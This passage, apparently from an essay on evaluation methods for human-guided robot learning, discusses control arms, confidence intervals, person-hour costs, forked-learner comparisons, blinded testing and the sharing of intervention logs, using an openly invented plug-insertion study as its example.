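| Seeds | One run per trainer and six new seeds per unguided arm; 50 tests per policy; standard deviation between runs of 8 points (guided), 15 (sparse) and 10 (dense) |
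| Person-hours for one policy | Guided 4.0 (demonstrations 0.5, pilots 2, practice 0.5, supervision 1); sparse 0.5; dense 6.5 (demonstrations 0.5, reward design 6) |
| Starting states | Plug in the gripper and socket fixed; gripper starts within a 5 by 5 cm square, turned by up to 10 degrees; the same 50 new positions test every policy |

Corrections raised the success rate by 30 percentage points compared with the same learner without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 46 points. They beat the dense reward by 6 points, but the interval runs from −6 to 18, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better.

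The strongest claim these results support is that, on this plug and within this range of starting positions, an hour of corrections from a briefly trained technician substantially improves this learner. Its performance is probably at most about 6 points worse than with the dense reward, and producing the first policy takes 4.0 person-hours instead of 6.5. A headline saying that human guidance beats autonomous learning would overstate the result.

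The saving in labour also depends on how many plugs the lab has. If the reward design, pilots and practice carry over to similar plugs, the guided arm needs 1.5 new hours of human work for each plug and the dense arm needs 0.5. The dense arm then takes less work in total from the fourth plug on.

### Is this too much to ask?

Researchers can fairly object that studies with people take a lot of time. In the invented study, using six trainers instead of one added 7.5 person-hours, about one working day. On a task that takes eight hours to train, five more trainers would add at least 40 person-hours. A lab that doesn't have the time can use one trainer, report that it did, and limit its claim to that person.

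Budgets often can't be matched exactly, because no formula converts a pilot session with a person into a number of simulator runs. An exact match may also be unnecessary. If the guided learner wins both when the two learners have equal robot time and when they have equal total cost, it hardly matters which of the two is matched. If it wins only one of these comparisons, readers need to see both.

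Researchers can also reuse the tuning done by the baseline's designers. Patterson and colleagues recommend testing on a task where earlier work showed the baseline doing well, since its designers probably tuned it carefully there. This works only if the settings come from the same task. In their Lunar Lander example, the standard algorithm DQN looked much worse than a rival when it used default settings from elsewhere, but improved greatly after retuning.

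The worry that strict controls favour well-funded groups is harder to answer. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may simply meet more of the checklist's criteria, but a small lab has reason to fear that reviewers will count its missing controls against it, whatever the official policy. Requiring the expensive controls only for strong claims reduces this problem, provided that reviewers accept papers with narrow claims.

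The control can also come from another lab. Pineau and colleagues point out that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo and BERT within months of their release, though both systems are far too expensive for most labs to train. A richer group can add a missing arm later if the first paper describes the other arms fully. Otherwise, the group may need the original team's help. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate results from 255 papers, in which the success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap may overstate the effect of their help.

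### Cheaper substitutes

One easy control is to copy a partly trained learner and continue training one copy with a person's help and the other without. Ankile and colleagues did this once in their rebuilt HIL-SERL experiment. In the simulated experiments for *Mulligan*, they also started several autonomous methods and the human-guided ones from the same policies, trained on the same demonstrations.

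A shared history removes some of the luck from the comparison. If each arm's results have a standard deviation of σ, and the two copies' results have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference over n pairs is

√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n).

With σ at 10 points, ρ at 0.7 and six pairs, the standard error of the difference between arms is 3.2 points, compared with 5.8 for six unrelated runs per arm. Matching the precision of the six pairs would take 20 unrelated runs per arm. The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and it will be lower if the learner is copied early, because the two versions then have more time to diverge.

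A copied run measures the value of help only from the point where it was copied. The effect of help can depend on its timing, as in the nut task, so researchers should choose that point in advance and report it. Copying at two or three points would test whether timing matters without repeating the early training.

Careful testing takes even less work. Ankile and colleagues shuffled the order of the policies in each round of tests, which takes a few lines of code, and hid from the operator which policy was running. They cite a case in which a policy dropped from 13 successes in 20 attempts to 0 in 8 from identical starting positions, after an unrelated change in the lab. If a team tests two methods on different days, a change like that could determine which one looks better.

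Labs can also release their logged human data. At a minimum, the log should record when each session began and ended and who was in control at every step. Readers can use this to calculate the number and length of interventions and the operator's total hours, which the published curves don't show. A company that can't share its camera images may still be able to share such a log.

Full recordings would let other researchers train new learners on the same human input, as Ji and Chen did with the ratings from GUIDE. Zhang and colleagues argue that shared datasets save effort and make comparisons fairer, because differences in expertise and equipment between labs no longer affect the results. But a recording can't supply feedback that depends on what the new learner does. An operator's corrections show how to recover from the old policy's mistakes, and a new policy will make different ones.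 Recorded corrections are therefore useful for comparing how well algorithms learn from fixed human data, but testing a new rule for when to ask for help still requires a person.
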